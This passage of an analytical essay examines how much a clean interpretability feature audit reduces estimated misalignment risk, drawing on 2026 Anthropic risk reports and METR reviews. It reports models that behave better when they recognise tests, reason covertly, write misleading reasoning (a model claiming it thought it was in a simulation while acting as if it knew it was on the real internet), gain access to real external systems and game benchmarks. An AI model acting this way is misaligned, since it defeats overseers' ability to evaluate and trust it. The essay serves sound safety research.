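Anthropic's published risk assessments depend much less on features than the essay might suggest. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to argue that the model couldn't have undermined its own safety assessment. Exploratory interpretability is one item in that argument, and others include the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to hide messages, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) bases its agreement partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. METR's main disagreement was about the assessment's sensitivity, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

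The next major assessment, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covers Claude Mythos Preview. It draws on monitoring during training, experience with earlier models, and how well the model can keep secrets and reason without writing its thoughts down. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. They include claims that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Features and interpretability do not appear in any of the eight. A feature audit would mainly support the claim about unnoticed misalignment. Anthropic also supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge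 of the training process and its wider alignment assessment. One limitation Anthropic gives is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment part of that report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

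The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. A few days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, but the reviewers didn't have it.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because models had limited ability, and that reason would have held even if feature recovery had collapsed in the summer of 2026. But it weakens as models become more capable, and developers will then need better evidence about what their models are trying to do. Features are one possible source of that evidence. Developers could therefore need reliable feature recovery more just as models approach a size at which it fails.

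Written reasoning is another candidate, and currently a more important one. Levine notes that safety practice relies on reading it, as investigators did after hundreds of AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, and what they do write can mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests. In one transcript, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence it was on the real internet and that its actions were consistent with knowing this.

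Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write it regardless of the underlying computation. A section heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, refers to Anthropic exposing its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### What a clean audit is worth

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines how Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Anthropic argued that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, and it detected none. A feature audit that finds no problems supports the same kind of inference, and the strength of that inference depends on how likely the audit was to detect a problem if there was one.

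Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a dangerous feature, and r the chance that the audit recovers that feature if it exists. Assume for now that auditors recognise the feature whenever they recover it and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining chance is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

For an invented prior of 5%, or 50 dangerous models in every 1,000:

| Recovery (r) | Dangerous models missed, out of 50 | Chance of danger after a clean result |
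|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 4% | 48 | 4.8% |

A clean audit lowers the estimated probability of danger about tenfold when recovery is 90%, but barely changes it when recovery is 4%, which is roughly what the best setting in Plascencia's planted-feature tests achieved.

The r in the formula is the chance of recovering the dangerous feature, which could be much lower than the average over all features. Suppose an SAE recovers 90% of features overall but only 10% of the rare ones, and the dangerous feature is rare. A clean result then leaves a 4.5% chance that the feature is present. Auditors also have to recognise the feature once the SAE recovers it. If the SAE recovers it 90% of the time but auditors overlook it in half of those cases, the effective r is 45% and the remaining chance is 2.8%.

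Repeating the audit helps only if the second attempt can find features the first missed. With two independent audits at 50% recovery each, the second lowers the chance from 2.6% to 1.3%. If both miss the same features because the model's activations are too crowded, the chance stays at 2.6%.

The possibility of a collapse enters the calculation through r. Suppose auditors measured 90% recovery on the last model and think there is some chance that it has since fallen to 4%:

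| Chance that recovery has collapsed | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 49% | 2.7% |

The forecast in the previous section put the probability of an abrupt failure at 2% under its default assumptions and 49% under the most pessimistic ones. A 2% chance barely affects how much auditors should trust a clean result, but a 49% chance removes nearly half of the benefit of having one.

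Real assessments can't yet estimate these numbers with any precision. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* explains that Anthropic uses the term "risk report" because "safety case" implies, in many other fields, rigorous methods backed by decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. Researchers have no record of dangerous models from which to estimate p, but they can measure something close to r.

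### Why silent failure is worse than visible failure

If auditors can see that recovery has failed, they discount the result. In the example, they would report a 4.8% chance of danger, and the developer could delay the release or run other tests. If they don't notice the failure, they would still report 0.5%, which understates the danger by a factor of nine.

A silent failure can leave a developer worse off than having no audit. Suppose behavioural tests would independently catch 60% of dangerous models. After a clean result, the tests alone leave a 2.1% chance that the model is dangerous, and adding an audit with 90% recovery lowers that to 0.2%. A developer who trusts the audit might drop the tests to save money. If recovery then falls to 4%, a clean audit leaves a 4.8% chance that the model is dangerous, more than twice the chance with the tests alone.

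Feature recovery is prone to silent failure because reconstruction can stay good while the code is wrong, and because an audit that finds nothing looks the same whether or not there was anything to find. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly". Auditors could still see a sign of failure in a rise in false leads, because past the threshold a solver returns wrong features instead of none. An audit that checks only a handful of leads would probably miss the increase.

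The search for the cybersecurity incidents shows how a miss can go unnoticed, although it involved transcripts and not features. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents. Nothing in that result suggested that the scan was incomplete, but it had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across the set in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident in it.

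The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful but small check on the method, because a search with only 47% sensitivity would still find all four about 5% of the time if detections were independent. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is little indication of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

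### Responses, by cost and evidence

| Response | Extra cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-feature check before each audit | Small | Standard on synthetic data; a pass is weak evidence about a model's own features |
| Stated conditions for withdrawing reliance | No computing, but possible delays | None for SAE audits |
| Iterative solver | About 100 times the encoding cost per token | Works with the true dictionary; barely helps with an SAE's |
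| Orthogonality penalty on the SAE | Small | Less absorption in one study |
| Training models to be easier to read | Very high | Simpler internal mechanisms in small models |
| Bounding the effect of what remains unread | Unknown | A research agenda |

Planting artificial features is the most useful check for the effort, because it reveals some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Auditors can add the artificial directions to the activations used to train the audit's own SAE, so they don't need a separate training run. A basic check needs few directions. If the SAE recovers all of 29 randomly chosen planted features, auditors can be 95% confident that it recovers at least 90% of features of that kind. With a few thousand, they could check each combination of rarity and token density separately. A failed check is a good reason to discard the audit, but a pass is much weaker evidence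 that the audit is sound.

Anthropic's exercises with deliberately misaligned models test more of the auditing process than planted directions do, because auditors have to find the feature, recognise it and connect it to the model's behaviour. The results therefore estimate the detection rate used in the audit calculation. But each exercise requires a training run, so a developer could do only a few per model, compared with thousands of planted directions. A goal that researchers install on purpose may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

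Either check is more useful if the developer has stated in advance what it will do after a failure. For example, a developer could promise to disregard a clean SAE audit if recovery of planted features on the densest 1% of tokens falls below 80% or drops by more than ten points from one model to the next. Such a rule also gives the developer a use for the forecast's leading indicators. The developer would have to recalculate the risk without the audit, but wouldn't have to stop work.

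There is some precedent for changing a rating because the evidence has become less certain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its risk rating in August to reflect uncertainty, while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Binding rules are harder to get. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance, while Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. An evaluator with access to the model could reduce this problem by running the checks and publishing the results itself.

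Running iterative solvers on every token takes a lot of compute, but auditors could use them only where a single pass is most likely to fail. If a solver takes 100 steps, each using about as much compute as one or two encodings, running it on the densest 1% of tokens adds one to two times the compute of the original encoding. The dictionary is a larger obstacle, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a solver barely helps when it uses an SAE's dictionary.

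One attempt to get a better dictionary adds an orthogonality penalty, which discourages SAE entries from pointing in similar directions. In the earlier "dog" and "labrador" example, a strong enough penalty would favour the true dictionary, because the true features are at right angles and the wrong entries aren't. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested such a penalty in *OrtSAE* (2025) and reported 65% less absorption than in standard SAEs. But some true features do point in similar directions, as neighbouring days of the week do if they lie on a ring. For those features, the penalty would push the learned directions away from the correct ones.

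Developers could instead force the language model to keep its features orthogonal. This would remove interference completely, but a model with 4,096 dimensions could then store only 4,096 features, which would probably make it far less capable. A milder option is to train the model to use fewer features at a time, because the solver's threshold is most sensitive to this number, k. With a million features, halving k from 100 to 50 cuts the dimensions required by the simple rule from 1,840 to 990.

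Researchers have tried several ways to train models to be more readable. Barez and colleagues list methods that make a model's features, weights or attention sparse. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most connections are zero. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so no developer would currently build a leading model this way. Levine urges mathematicians to look for architectures and training methods that learn the same task more legibly.

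Another approach is to assume that some features will stay hidden and to bound their effects. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing renormalisation from physics, a set of methods for describing a system at a coarse scale while tracking the effect of finer detail. For neural networks, they want guarantees, or at least diagnostics, for when an interpretation can safely ignore fine detail. If this worked, auditors could rule out a problem without recovering every feature. It is so far a research agenda, and a dangerous feature might be the kind of small detail with large effects for which no useful bound exists.

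### Whether any plan should need full recovery

Many researchers would say that a sudden failure matters little, because no sensible plan depends on full recovery. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues along these lines in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that any current approach can show with high reliability that a model isn't deceptive, but he still values interpretability as one layer of defence among several, since each layer can catch problems that the others miss. On this view, losing one imperfect layer is a setback that a good plan should be able to absorb.

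This view is right about how developers should plan, and the 2026 risk reports suggest that they already plan this way. Developers never had near-complete feature recovery, so a safety plan that depended on it already had a serious problem before any abrupt failure.

The argument is weaker if the layers fail together. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and three layers would each catch half of all dangerous models. If the layers fail independently, passing all three lowers that chance to 0.7%. If they all miss the same half, passing lowers it only to 2.6%. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and may have activations too crowded to read. All three changes could happen within a single generation of models.

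Developers who rely on a layered plan also need to know roughly how good each layer is. They can compensate for a layer that catches 4% of problems, but not if everyone involved believes it catches 90%. The other layers can't easily reveal the mistake, because nobody has measured them well either. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to game the existing alignment benchmarks. SAEs have an advantage here because researchers can plant a feature in the activations and count how often the SAE finds it. They have no equally easy way to measure how often a behavioural test misses a hidden goal.
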